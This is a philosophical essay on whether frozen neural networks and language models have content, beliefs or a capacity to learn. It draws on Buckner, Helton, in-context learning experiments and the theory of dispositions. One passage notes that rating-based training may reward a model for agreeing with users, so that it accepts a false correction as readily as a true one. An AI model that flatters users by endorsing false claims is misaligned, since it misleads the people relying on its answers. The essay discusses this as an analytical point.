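Bickhard argues that a system must be able to detect errors in its own representations. An error that only an outside observer could notice would make no difference to the system, and it would be hard to say why the error belonged to the system and not to the observer's description. Buckner, who names Bickhard as a precursor of his own theory, says that Bielecka and Miłkowski use error detection to explain what representations do in a cognitive system that a mere chain of causes would not.

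The frozen copy of the duck detector has trouble meeting this standard. It often wrongly predicts quacking on pond two, but nothing in the network compares those predictions with the silence that follows. The training software used to make that comparison, but the developers have disconnected it. The learning copy does better only if the training software counts as part of the system.

But comparing a prediction with an input doesn't require changing weights. Suppose the frozen copy contains a further state, E, which receives the predicted probability of quacking, q, and a signal h that is 1 if a quack arrives within a minute and 0 if it doesn't. Fixed weights of +1 and −1 are enough to compute

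e = q − h

If q is 0.8, then e is 0.8 after a silent minute and −0.2 after a quack. E fires whenever e is above 0.5. The network needs to hold the prediction for a minute, but it can do this in its activations.

E would be useful but fallible. Suppose 80% of ducks quack within the minute and decoys never do. Of the 92.5 objects expected to set off D on pond two, 9.5 are silent ducks and 45 are decoys. E therefore fires 54.5 times, and 83% of those firings follow D's response to a decoy.

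If E had no effect on anything, it would be hard to say that the network had detected an error rather than just contained information about one. So suppose that E suppresses D and changes the answer from "yes" to "no". The network now corrects its answer about each silent decoy after a minute, but its weights stay the same, and the next decoy sets off D again.

Whether this is enough depends on the theory. On Buckner's reading, Bielecka and Miłkowski require only that the system be able to detect the error. Buckner himself also requires a disposition to make the error less likely in future. The frozen copy with E falls between Fodor's frogs, which never recover from their mistakes about flies, and people, who do, because it recovers from every mistake about a silent decoy but keeps making the same mistake.

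Error detection seems more relevant to whether D has content than to which content it has. Neither the missing quack nor E's firing shows whether D wrongly represented a duck or correctly represented something that looks like one. Adding another state to check E wouldn't help, since the same question would arise about what that state detects.

There is also some reason to doubt that content always requires error detection. Suppose the microphone that picks up the quacking breaks. E can no longer detect errors, but D still responds to the same objects and gives the same first answers. It would be surprising if D lost its content until someone repaired the microphone. A defender of the requirement could say that the network still has the ability to detect errors and only lacks the opportunity, like a sighted person in a dark room. That reply is less convincing if the network never had a microphone.

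### Beliefs that nobody could revise

Asymmetric dependence and error detection are supposed to be conditions on content. The philosopher Grace Helton proposes a condition on belief, which requires more than content. Helton (2020), in *If You Can’t Change What You Believe, You Don’t Believe It*, argues from two premises:

1. If someone believes something and has sufficiently strong, undefeated evidence against it, they have a rational obligation to revise the belief, though other obligations may outweigh it.
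2. If someone has a rational obligation to revise a mental state, they can revise it, given the psychological mechanisms and skills they already have.

It follows that people can revise their beliefs when they have such evidence. A state that its owner couldn't revise is not a belief.

Helton supports the first premise with everyday examples. If you believe there is fruit on the kitchen table and then see an empty bowl, you ought to change your mind. For the second, she says that someone who can't read Mandarin isn't rationally required to correct a belief in response to a Mandarin text, although a Mandarin reader might be. It makes no difference that the first person could take lessons, because they would give her a new skill.

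This sense of "can" is weaker than it may sound. It doesn't require voluntary control, since people can fall asleep or recognise a friend's voice, but not at will. It holds a person's mechanisms and skills fixed but lets their other mental states vary. Someone too fond of a friend to accept that she is a thief may still be able, in Helton's sense, to revise their belief that she is honest, because they would do so if the fondness went away.

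People can also have beliefs without being inclined to revise them. In an experiment by Schwind and colleagues, people chose which of eight arguments to read about using medicine to improve healthy people's abilities. They tended to choose arguments for their own side, and their views hardly changed. But they moderated their views when the researchers encouraged them to read an argument for the other side, so they had been able to revise them all along.

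Helton's main example of a state that fails the test is Sheryl's view that the local farmers' market is on Fridays. Sheryl formed this view on good evidence, but a small brain lesion has since made her unable to give it up. When the market moves to Sundays, she sees the flyers, her friends tell her repeatedly, and she comes across the market on a Sunday, yet she still turns up every Friday to shop. Helton concludes that Sheryl no longer believes that the market is on Fridays.

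This is hard to accept, because Sheryl sincerely says that the market is on Fridays, acts on it and draws conclusions from it. Helton replies that none of these guarantees belief. A self-deceived man may sincerely say that his husband is faithful while believing otherwise. A person pretending to be an elephant acts on the pretence, and a geometry student can draw conclusions from the supposition that some triangle has four sides. But Sheryl does all three at once, and in every part of her life. Helton's only example of a pretence this extensive comes from a novel in which an abused teenager treats her uncle as a vampire, and readers could reasonably say that the girl believes he is one. So the argument that Sheryl lacks the belief depends mostly on the two premises.

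### Which of a frozen model's states could be beliefs?

A frozen network partly resembles Sheryl. When D fires for a decoy, the network enters a temporary state that we might call the judgement that this object is a duck. If silence leads E to suppress D, the network has given up that judgement in response to evidence, using mechanisms it already has. So a frozen network could pass Helton's test for judgements about the object in front of it.

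The network's weights also store a general expectation that things with a duck's outline will quack. No number of silent decoys will change that expectation after freezing. If it counts as one of the network's mental states, it is like Sheryl's view about the market, and it isn't a belief. (Whether a language model that accepts a correction during a conversation has revised anything it had stored is a further question.)

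Helton allows that a view against which there could be no evidence, such as that nothing is both round and square, trivially meets the requirement, because its owner never fails to revise it when she should. Oddly, a frozen model could therefore believe this, while its equally fixed view about the date of a market could not be a belief.

Developers could restart the training. Helton's *The Revisability View of Belief*, an earlier draft of the paper, says that for machines we should hold fixed the typical mechanisms of machine psychology. It also says that a goldfish's state shouldn't count as revisable just because the fish would revise it after turning into an orangutan. Restarting the training might be like that transformation, or it might be more like waking someone up. Helton's account doesn't settle which, because it doesn't specify whether an optimiser that the developers have switched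 off is one of the network's current mechanisms.

### Bishop's and Van Leeuwen's objections

The philosophers Michael Bishop and Neil Van Leeuwen published comments on the draft. Bishop imagines two physically identical people who both have Sheryl's lesion. One sees the flyers, and the other happens never to meet any evidence against her view. The draft considered only the evidence a person actually has, so the second person passed trivially and could count as a believer, while the first couldn't. Yet the two did not differ before the flyers appeared. Helton replied by changing the test to ask whether a person *would* revise the view if such evidence turned up, and the published paper includes this change. Under the revised test, the frozen copy's general expectation stops being a belief when the developers freeze it on pond one, rather than when it meets its first decoy on pond two.

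Bishop also describes a person with 18 views that he could revise one at a time, but whose conjunction is too complicated for him to revise. Helton accepts that, on her account, he could believe each view but not their conjunction. Bishop then asks her to suppose that he bets on two claims and on a complicated third claim that he sees follows from them. His cleverer sister places the same bets. Only she can revise the third claim, so on Helton's account only she believes it, though they behave in exactly the same way. Helton answers that both *accept* the claim, in a broad sense that includes belief, and that this acceptance explains the bets.

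Bishop objects that belief then plays no part in explaining behaviour. Helton concedes that beliefs guide action only because they are acceptances, but she says we still need belief to explain why some acceptances change in response to evidence. This seems a sensible way to describe the frozen and learning copies. They give the same answer to the first decoy for the same reason, and whether either has a belief matters only for what happens as the evidence builds up.

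Another of Bishop's examples is a sportswriter who holds a mathematical view that she could revise only after years of work. At 33 she has just enough time left to live to do that work, but by 34 it is too late. If beliefs must be revisable, she seems to lose one on her birthday without having thought about it. Helton allows that there may be no definite answer about whether some states are beliefs.

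Van Leeuwen accepts much of Helton's conclusion but not her argument for it. He compares it with an argument that a dog called Ireland can come when her owners call, because she ought to come, and if she ought to, she can. But we should find out whether the dog can hear before deciding what she ought to do. Helton agrees that facts about ability can overturn a norm. She says that if psychologists had found that people could revise few or none of their views, we should give up her theory rather than conclude that people have no beliefs. In the published paper, she treats a similar norm the same way. Some evidence suggests that people automatically believe whatever they consider, and so may be unable to form beliefs only on good evidence. If so, she says, no norm requires them to do so.

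This reply works less well for frozen models. Helton can start from the fact that people have many beliefs and check that her norm doesn't rule those beliefs out. We have no similar starting point for models. A frozen network can't revise what its weights store. Helton would infer that those states aren't beliefs, but someone else could infer that the norm applies only to believers who can revise their beliefs. This narrower norm would still explain why you ought to change your mind about the fruit. Helton says in the draft that giving up her norm would separate belief from rationality and make it less interesting as a category. That would be a serious loss if the norm applied to nobody, but the narrower norm applies to almost every human belief, so the loss seems small.

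### Losing a belief without losing content

Even if Helton is right, freezing wouldn't remove a state's content. She says a state that fails her test may be a supposition, a passing thought or a pretence, and all of these have content. The geometry student's supposition is about triangles. Sheryl's state is false because it represents the market as being on Fridays. In a note to the draft, Helton allows that the lesion might have destroyed Sheryl's belief and replaced it with a delusion that has the same content.

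None of these labels fits a frozen model very well. People usually drop a supposition once it has served its purpose, and someone who is pretending normally has other states that are beliefs. "Acceptance" in Helton's broad sense is closer, because it only requires treating something as being the case. Helton gives only a necessary condition for belief, so a frozen model that met it might still have no beliefs for other reasons.

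Her test also couldn't be what gives a state its content, because we need to know the content before we can apply the test. A silent plastic object is evidence against "this is a duck" but not against "this looks like a duck". If D means "duck", the original frozen copy, which lacks E, can't give up its judgement about the decoy when the quack fails to come, so by Helton's test the judgement isn't a belief. If D means "looks like a duck", the relevant evidence is a better view of the object. D might fire for a distant swan and stop firing as the swan comes closer, with no change in the weights. So the frozen copy meets Helton's test more easily when D's content implies less about the world.

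## Does learning within a conversation count as learning?

A frozen model can get better at a task while people are using it. A language model given a country's name is more likely to answer with its capital if the input first pairs a few other countries with their capitals. This is called in-context learning, and it changes no weights. The error detector E corrected the duck detector's answer about each silent decoy but had no effect on how the network treated the next one. In-context learning goes further because it carries something over from one case to the next, at least until the conversation ends.

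For both Buckner and Helton, a lot depends on the ability to change in response to evidence, so it matters whether a model's changes within a conversation are the right kind. That depends partly on how they happen.

### Fitting a rule with fixed weights

Linear regression is the simplest case to work through. The task is to predict a number y from a list of numbers x using a rule of the form y = w·x, where w is a list of coefficients. The dot product w·x multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the results. Suppose we have two examples, x = (1, 0) with y = 2 and x = (0, 1) with y = 3, and we want to predict y for x = (1, 1).

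One method is gradient descent, which adjusts the coefficients as an optimiser adjusts weights in training. Let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors, and let the coefficients start at zero, so that the rule predicts 0 for everything. One step of size η then gives

w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ

With η = 1, this is 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (2, 3), so the prediction for (1, 1) is 5. We can also write the prediction for a new input x without mentioning w:

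prediction = Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

An attention layer, the part of a language model that combines information from different positions in the text, can compute this sum. At each position, fixed weights produce a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the current position's query with the keys at other positions, multiplies each value by how well its key matches, and adds the results. If each example's key is its xᵢ, its value is its yᵢ, and the query is the new x, the layer's output is 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 5. If the second example's y had been 4, the same weights would have produced 6. This calculation is exact for linear attention, but ordinary language models also rescale the matches with a function called softmax.

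von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that suitable weights make a linear attention layer equivalent to a step of gradient descent. (Their loss averages over the examples, so they would need a step size of 2 to get 5 here.) They also checked whether training finds such weights. They trained a single layer on a stream of regression problems, typically with ten examples each and a different hidden rule every time. On 10,000 new problems, its predictions almost perfectly matched those of one gradient step with a well-chosen step size. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the ones they had worked out by hand. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) supports this with a proof that, for data of this kind, the best possible weights for such a layer implement one gradient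 step.

One step isn't always enough. If we add a third example that fits the same rule, with (1, 1) going with 5, the sum for the query (1, 1) becomes 2 + 3 + 5 × 2 = 15, because a step size of 1 is too large for these examples. Repeating a smaller step would work better, and a network can do this with several layers. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, each layer subtracts its step's contribution to the predictions from the examples' y values, so the next layer works on the remaining error. With the two original examples and a step size of 0.5, the prediction for (1, 1) is 2.5 after one layer, with remaining errors of 1 and 1.5 on the examples. After two layers, the prediction is 3.75.

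So a frozen network can, in principle, calculate its errors on the examples in its input and reduce them. The single layer that starts from zero does this only trivially. Its initial prediction is 0, so its "error" on each example is just the answer, and it never has to compare a prediction with an answer. The deeper network does make that comparison.

### Do language models learn this way?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that results about networks trained only on regression problems are weak evidence about networks trained on ordinary text. They point out that if the hand-built solution were scaled to the size of LLaMa-7B, an early open language model, more than 99.99% of the entries in the matrices that produce keys and queries would be zero. The actual model's weights are far less sparse.

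Their other main argument concerns order. Gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result whatever order they come in, but a language model's output can depend on the order of the examples in its prompt. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMa-7B eight examples of a news-classification task in ten different orders. Its output probabilities varied more than when they trained it on the same examples by gradient descent, even with versions of gradient descent that are somewhat sensitive to order. Training on eight examples reached only 42% accuracy, compared with 69% for 512 examples. In-context learning generally did better than training when both used the same few examples.

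Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may recognise the task from the examples and then rely on what it learned in training. For example, *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) discusses a prompt that pairs France with Paris and Spain with Madrid, and leaves the model to complete the pair for Japan. The model can't copy "Tokyo" from the prompt, so it must have learned in training that Tokyo is Japan's capital. The examples only show that the task is to name capitals. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) intervened on the activations of one small model, Gemma-2 2B, to trace how it works out the task in five cases of this sort. They found that it first interprets each example in context and then combines what the examples show about the task.

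The evidence that real language models learn in context by gradient descent is fairly weak, and von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only part of a complex process. But in-context learning needn't be gradient descent to count as learning. We would still say that a raven learns if we found that its brain doesn't use a backward pass. The suggestion that models only recognise tasks is a stronger objection, because a model that only selects from what it already knows hasn't learned anything about capitals.

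### Treating context as a change of weights

Another way to argue that in-context learning is real learning is to show that it amounts to changing the weights after all. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove a result that seems to show this. They consider an attention layer followed by an ordinary layer with weights W. For a given query, let a be the attention layer's output without the context and a′ its output with the context. The network would produce the same result without the context if someone changed W by

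ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / |a|²

where aᵀ is a written as a row. This is the smallest change that has the required effect on the layer's input to the rest of the network.

Suppose, for example, that the layers work with single numbers. The attention layer outputs 3 without the context and 4.5 with it, and the next layer multiplies by a weight of 2, so the result with the context is 9. Adding the context has the same effect as raising the weight from 2 to 3, which would give 9 without the context.

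Dherin and colleagues confirmed the result numerically in a ten-layer network, with differences of about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the result to every position in the text and to more realistic layers.

The result is correct, but it doesn't show that a frozen model learns. As Dherin and colleagues emphasise, the weight change is only implicit, since the hardware never computes it. It also differs from one query to the next. If another query gave 1 without the context and 2 with it, the equivalent weight would be 4 rather than 3. Training, by contrast, produces one new set of weights that the network uses for every query.

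The result is also too general to establish learning. It holds for any text, even text without examples, and for any weights, even a network's random weights before training. If this equivalence were enough for learning, a random network would learn whenever someone typed a sentence into it. Dherin and colleagues also describe the successive implicit changes as steps of gradient descent, but they concede that this is partly a matter of algebra, because any series of additions to W can be written as gradient descent on some loss.

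Their experiments show that a context can substitute for training in simple cases, which the theorem alone doesn't establish. They compared the implicit changes with actual training on the same regression examples, and found that both reduced the error in similar ways and pushed the weights in similar directions. They also calculated a single fixed change that approximates a context's effect on many queries, including queries they hadn't used in the calculation.

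### Familiar words in a new arrangement

If in-context learning were only a matter of recognising tasks, a model couldn't learn a newly invented, arbitrary arrangement. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*. They placed 16 familiar but unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then generated a long list of words by moving repeatedly from one word to a horizontal or vertical neighbour. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, saw only the list and had to continue it with a neighbour of the last word.

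As the list grew, the model put more of its probability on permitted words. In a later reproduction, this share reached about 90% after roughly 1,000 words. Park and colleagues also averaged the model's activations for each word over the most recent part of the list and plotted these averages in the two dimensions in which they varied most. With enough context, the plot looked like the grid. In a similar experiment with words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" had similar activations in an early layer, as their ordinary meanings would suggest. By layer 26, they were on opposite sides of the ring, where the researchers had put them.

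Conceptual role semantics inspired Park and colleagues. On that view, the experiment seems to change content without changing the weights, because it changes the relations among the word states.

The old relations don't always disappear, though. When the researchers put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the activations still showed the ordinary order in the two main dimensions, with the scrambled order in the third and fourth. Even so, with enough context the model's predictions followed the scrambled order.

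*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation of how the model chooses the next word than the idea that it learns a map of the grid and uses it. Language models contain attention heads, which are separate attention computations within a layer. Some copy information from each word to the word after it, and others use that information to find what followed the current word earlier in the text. If "bird" came after "apple" earlier, these heads together predict "bird" the next time "apple" appears. This rule always gives a permitted word because the walk only moves between neighbours.

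To test the explanation, the researchers switched off various heads and measured the probability that the model gave to permitted words:

| Heads switched off | Probability on permitted words | Grid visible in the activations? |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Yes |
| 32 that find what followed the current word | about 0.40 | Yes |
| 32 that copy from the previous word | about 0.30 | No |
| 32 chosen at random from the rest | about 0.85 | Not reported |

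In the second row, the grid survives but the model performs badly, so having the grid isn't enough to do the task. The grid may even be a by-product. The researchers gave each of the 16 words a list of random numbers and added to each list the average of its neighbours' lists. This one step produced a grid. Copying heads would have much the same effect if they mix each word's activations with those of the word before it, which is always a neighbour.

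This explanation has gaps. For example, the copying heads are active from the start, but the grid becomes clear only late in the list. Park and colleagues had also found that changing the activations along the main dimensions affected the model's predictions, though they called this analysis preliminary. Still, it would be rash to treat the plots as evidence that the model's states are about positions on the grid. As with the probes discussed earlier, we need to know whether the model uses the structure the plots show.

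Either way, the model has picked up something new. The copying rule came from training, but only the context could have supplied the pairs it recalls, such as "apple" next to "bird" on this grid.

### Can a model use what it has picked up?

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, gave models a walk around the grid, then pairs of words related by an unstated rule, such as "go from each word to the word two steps below it". The models had to apply the rule to a new word. The two words in each pair were never neighbours, so the models couldn't copy the answer from the walk.

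Four open models with between 4 and 27 billion weights did poorly, reaching only about 40% accuracy on the four-by-four grid. Some of them scored over 75% when the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, so the rule itself wasn't the main obstacle. The models' activations also reflected the grid while they processed the walk, but less well when the same words came up again in the examples of the rule. Lepori and colleagues call the representations "largely inert", meaning that the information is there but the model doesn't use it for the new task.

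The models reliably continued a walk when it was part of their own unfinished reply, but did much worse when it was in the user's message and they had to begin a new reply, even though the grid was just as visible in their activations. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering, could apply the rules to words arranged in a line but also failed on grids.

The models' difficulty is partly due to prompting. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put complete worked demonstrations before the task. Each contained a walk, examples of the rule and an answer. The words were in different places each time, so the model could learn how to use a layout but couldn't copy one from an earlier demonstration. With up to 32 demonstrations, performance improved in nine models from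 seven families.

The demonstrations moved the information about the grid to a different set of directions in activation space, but didn't make the grid any easier to read from the activations. Erasing this information hurt the models' performance more than erasing an equal number of random directions, and the difference was greater with demonstrations. This suggests that the demonstrations led the models to use information they had previously only contained. Matsutani and colleagues say that the models still use this information only partially, and that shortcuts, such as ruling out some possible answers, also contribute to the improvement.

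Whether the states in this experiment affect the model's answers depends on what came earlier in the prompt. By contrast, the duck detector's state G, which fired for shiny plastic, could never affect the frozen copy's answers. On theories that say a state has content only if the system uses it, the same frozen model may have a state about the grid in one conversation and only unused information about it in another.

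### Learning a fact and going along with a correction

It can also be hard to tell whether a model has learned from a user's correction. Suppose a language model says the farmers' market is on Fridays. The user says it has moved to Sundays, and the model replies, "You're right, it's on Sundays." The model may be responding to evidence, but training on people's ratings may also have rewarded it for agreeing with users. It might have accepted a false correction just as quickly.

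One way to tell the difference is to check whether the model uses the new information when the user later asks which day to keep free or whether a Saturday visitor will miss the market. The grid experiments suggest that it might not, because a model can continue a walk correctly and still be unable to work out what is two steps away. A correct continuation is therefore weak evidence that a model has taken in a fact in a form it can use elsewhere. The experiments don't show how often models fail to draw the consequences of a correction, since they use arbitrary arrangements of words rather than claims about the world.

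It also matters whether the model responds to the strength of the evidence. Park and colleagues' results are encouraging in one respect, because the model needed a lot of context before its predictions followed the new arrangement. But more context in this experiment just meant more repetition. If a user repeated a false claim a hundred times, a good learner wouldn't treat that as a hundred times as much evidence.

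A model may also correct itself without help from a user. Reasoning models have a chance to do this because they can go back over what they have written before answering. When Lepori and colleagues removed the reasoning on the grid tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse throughout, but the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did substantially better. This suggests that more opportunity to reconsider doesn't always lead to a better answer, though it doesn't show how many of the reasoning steps were corrections.

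Complying with a correction doesn't rule out learning from it. A child who takes her father's word that the tiger isn't a kitty has learned something, as long as she then treats tigers differently.

### Is the change the right kind?

The best reason to call in-context learning a kind of learning is that errors can change a model's later behaviour to better fit the evidence. Suppose we give the frozen duck detector a record of the pond as part of its input. The detector describes each object by two features, a duck's outline and a plastic shine, so a duck is (1, 0) and a decoy is (1, 1). After training, its coefficients are (1, 0), so it predicts a quack from anything with the outline. The record contains one duck that quacked, scored as 1, and one silent decoy, scored as 0. The detector's prediction was right for the duck and wrong for the decoy.

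Two gradient steps of size 0.5 change the coefficients to (0.75, −0.5). The network now predicts a quack with strength 0.75 for the next duck and 0.25 for the next decoy, and further steps would bring these values closer to 1 and 0. Two attention layers with suitable fixed weights could do the same calculation. So a frozen network can treat the second decoy differently because its prediction for the first was wrong.

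The most obvious objection is that the change doesn't last. When the record is gone, the coefficients are (1, 0) again, and the next decoy fools the network as the first did. I think this objection is weaker than it looks. People say a hotel guest has learned her room number even if she forgets it within days, because the information guided her behaviour for as long as she needed it. A stronger version of the objection is that the guest could have remembered the number for years if it had mattered, whereas nothing that happens in a conversation can make a frozen model retain information afterwards.

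Another objection is that training fixed the weights that do the adjusting, so the model is only carrying out a procedure it already had. The same is true of any learner at the moment it learns. A raven doesn't choose how its brain responds to surprise either. The objection is stronger where training also supplied the answer, as with Japan and Tokyo, and much weaker for the random grid, because training couldn't have supplied the layout.

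### What this means for Buckner and Helton

Buckner ties a state's content to where error correction would lead. On the strict reading of his definition, the frozen copy lost the content "duck" because it couldn't improve. A frozen network that learns in context can improve, though only temporarily, and its fixed weights give it that ability from the start of every conversation. If temporary improvement is enough, such a network could be wrong about the first decoy it meets, even on the strict reading.

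Three conditions would have to hold, however. First, the network would have to detect the error itself, by comparing what it expected with what happened. The two-layer duck detector does this, but attention heads that just recall what followed a word before do not. A user who says "wrong" may be too similar to the keeper whose verdicts Buckner excludes. Second, D itself would have to change, not just the network's expectation of quacking. Third, the corrections would have to move D towards tracking ducks. In Park and colleagues' experiment, the states for "apple" changed in a way that had nothing to do with apples, because the context was about a grid. If that counts as the relevant kind of learning, what a state is on course to track depends heavily on the prompt.

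Real language models may meet these conditions for some states, but none of these experiments shows that they do. Buckner could also require the improvement to last beyond the conversation, since he attributes ambitious contents in order to predict responses to mistakes. For a model that learns in context, the prediction that D will stop firing for decoys might hold for the rest of the conversation but fail in the next one.

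Helton requires beliefs to be revisable in response to strong evidence, but she doesn't obviously require the revision to be permanent. A version of Sheryl might read the flyer, agree that the market is on Sundays and plan her weekend accordingly, but wake up the next day convinced that it is on Fridays. If she had forgotten the flyer and had no view, we could say that she revised her belief and then lost it. But her old view comes back, which suggests that it was stored all along and that the flyer only overrode it.

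The scrambled weekdays example looks similar. The ordinary order of the days remained in the two main dimensions of the model's activations while its predictions followed the new order. A conversation likewise doesn't change whatever a frozen model's weights store about the market. By Helton's test, the stored view isn't a belief, because no evidence in a prompt can revise it. The model's conclusions during the conversation are better candidates for belief. If the model can take up the user's evidence, use it to answer other questions and give it up when better evidence arrives, it meets her condition for as long as the conversation lasts.

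## Which system has to be able to learn?

Users can't change what a frozen model has stored by typing to it, but its developers can change it at any time. If they reconnect the frozen duck detector to an optimiser, it can learn about decoys just as the learning copy did. So perhaps the frozen copy can learn and just isn't being trained. On the strict reading of Buckner's theory, D keeps the content "duck" only if the copy can still improve. Whether it can depends on what we count as the learner, which could be the weights, the software around them or the company that runs both.

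### Packed glass and dead wires

Philosophers would call the ability to learn a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. An object can have a disposition without ever showing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the simplest analysis, in which an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C occurred. For learning, C is evidence of error and M is a lasting change in response. By this analysis, the frozen copy has no disposition to learn, because it wouldn't change no matter how many decoys stayed silent.

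But the analysis has well-known counterexamples. A glass in a box full of packing material wouldn't break if someone struck it, but it still seems fragile. The packing masks its fragility. Turyn's *On dispositional masks* describes masking as interrupting the causal chain that would normally lead an object to show its disposition. If freezing works like packing, the frozen copy still has its learning disposition, and D can still mean "duck" there. The prediction that D will stop firing for decoys would then come true only if someone unfroze the copy first, just as the glass would break only if someone removed the packing first.

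How well this comparison works depends on how the developers froze the network. Suppose the training software still runs beside the detector on pond two. It compares the predicted quack with the silence and works out how each weight should change, but the developers have set the size of the change to zero. That setting interrupts a causal chain that has already started, so the network and its software together are much like the packed glass. Usually, though, the developers release the weights without the training software, so no such chain starts. The packed glass will break when struck if we remove the packing, but the released weights will learn only if we add something, such as training software.

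Other counterexamples involve devices called finks. C. B. Martin imagined a dead electrical wire attached to a device that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes it live. The wire would conduct electricity if a conductor touched it, but while it is dead, it isn't disposed to conduct. In reverse, the device makes a live wire go dead whenever a conductor is about to touch it. *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* defines a finkish disposition in this second way, as one that disappears in the circumstances that would normally bring it out.

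Ordinary freezing isn't finkish, because developers choose when to switch learning off regardless of the errors the network is making. A finkish learner would be a network that updates while errors are rare but has a safety program that stops all updates when they become frequent. It would lose its ability to learn whenever it had something to learn. Before the errors arrive, such a network is disposed to learn, so D could mean "duck" even though the network will never correct its response to decoys.

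A more common case is a provider that keeps a model frozen but resumes training if enough users complain. The model would then change if it made enough mistakes, but this doesn't give it a disposition to learn, just as the presence of Martin's device doesn't make the dead wire live. This is a problem for the lenient reading of Buckner's definition, which depends on how D would change if something revised it. D could change towards ducks because the provider would resume training, even if the network had no tendency to correct itself.

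David Lewis revised the simple analysis to deal with finks. On his version, the object must have some intrinsic property that would combine with C to cause M if the object kept it long enough. An intrinsic property is one that doesn't depend on the object's surroundings. A live wire has such a property, its free electrons, and the dead wire doesn't. The released weights of the duck detector don't have one either, because combining those numbers with a failed prediction doesn't cause any lasting change.

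### The key and the lock

Lewis assumed that dispositions are intrinsic, which means that perfect duplicates governed by the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. Sydney Shoemaker's front-door key seems to be a counterexample. It is disposed to open his door, but it would lose that disposition if someone changed the lock, even though the key stayed the same. The two copies of the duck detector have identical weights when the developers freeze one of them. If only the unfrozen copy is disposed to learn, then that disposition isn't intrinsic to the weights, just as the power to open Shoemaker's door isn't intrinsic to his key.

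Some philosophers reply that the key's real disposition is to open locks of a certain type, which it keeps whatever lock is on the door. Similarly, both copies of the detector are disposed to change in certain ways under certain kinds of training, and freezing doesn't remove this trainability. But trainability is too common to give D the content "duck". A network with random weights has it too, and the collector's training would move the detector's weights towards "duck or decoy" instead. A block of marble is likewise disposed to become a statue of a duck or a swan, depending on how a sculptor works on it.

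Jennifer McKitrick argues that some dispositions, such as visibility and vulnerability, are extrinsic. If the ability to learn is also extrinsic, the learning copy is a learner because of what it is connected to, and on the strict reading D would lose the content "duck" if someone unplugged a cable. That is odd but perhaps not a decisive objection, since history-based theories also let content depend on something other than the present weights, although unplugging a cable can't change a training history.

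We could instead count the training software as part of the system, which would make the learning disposition intrinsic to the larger whole. But then the setting that switches updates off is inside the system too. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird deny that a person who makes mistakes in following a rule, such as the rule for addition, has a straightforward but masked disposition to follow it. Their reason is that some of her interfering dispositions are relatively permanent and intrinsic to her. By the same reasoning, a system whose own settings permanently prevent updates lacks the disposition to learn, rather than having a masked one. Philosophers disagree about whether an object's intrinsic properties can mask its dispositions, but this reasoning suggests that "merely not in training" suits a system that still has its training software and an off-switch that someone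 outside it controls. "Unable to learn" better describes the released weights by themselves.

### Four candidates

Many AI products now combine a language model with other software that searches documents, stores notes, runs code or operates a computer. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the representational content in such a system belongs to the base model, a planning module, the temporary state of the whole system, or a loop of tool use that extends over time. They suggest that different components might acquire content through different histories and roles. The component that has a state might also differ from the one that can correct it.

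| Candidate learner | What detects the error | What changes | How long the change lasts | Is D still there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released weights alone | Nothing | Nothing | Not applicable | Yes, unchanged |
| Agent with written memory | Often a test, tool or user outside the network | Stored text | Until someone or something deletes the text | Yes, unchanged |
| Network that updates during use | Software that compares predictions with the next input | Some of the weights | From one document to indefinitely | Probably, in altered form |
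| Developer's retraining cycle | Users, scoring programs and engineers | Weights, in a new version | Until later training undoes it | Only if the new version builds on the old weights |

Most deployed language models are still frozen while people use them, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reported in January 2026. In April 2026, *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues) still treated "train then deploy" as the normal pattern, which its method was meant to replace. The other three candidates are all ways to get around the deployed model being frozen.

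### Notes that outlast the conversation

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools that let it, for example, search files, run a command and read the result. Developers can give it a memory that lasts from one task to the next without changing its weights. Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, describes an earlier version of this idea, in which a network keeps an explicit record of each situation it has encountered and what followed. In a new situation, it averages the recorded outcomes, giving more weight to those from similar situations.

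Suppose the frozen duck detector has such a record. It contains two shiny objects that stayed silent, scored as 0, and one dull object that quacked, scored as 1. A new shiny object has a similarity of 0.9 to each of the silent ones and 0.2 to the one that quacked. The predicted quack is then

(0.9 × 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.2 × 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2) = 0.1

After only two examples, and without any change to its weights, the system now predicts that shiny objects will be silent. As Shea notes, a new record doesn't interfere with what the network has already learned, but searching the records takes longer as they accumulate.

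In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of adaptation with changes to the weights. They tested a language model with 9 billion weights on 109 tasks in four settings, such as fixing faults in one software project or repairing queries to one database. Within each setting the tasks came one after another, and the model made 16 attempts at each task before it could learn from it, so a higher score meant that earlier tasks had helped with later ones. Some versions put records of earlier attempts into the model's context, some updated a small set of additional weights, and some did both.

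| Version | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory, no weight updates | 28.8% |
| Weight updates by self-distillation | 27.1% |
| Weight updates by reinforcement learning | 37.0% |
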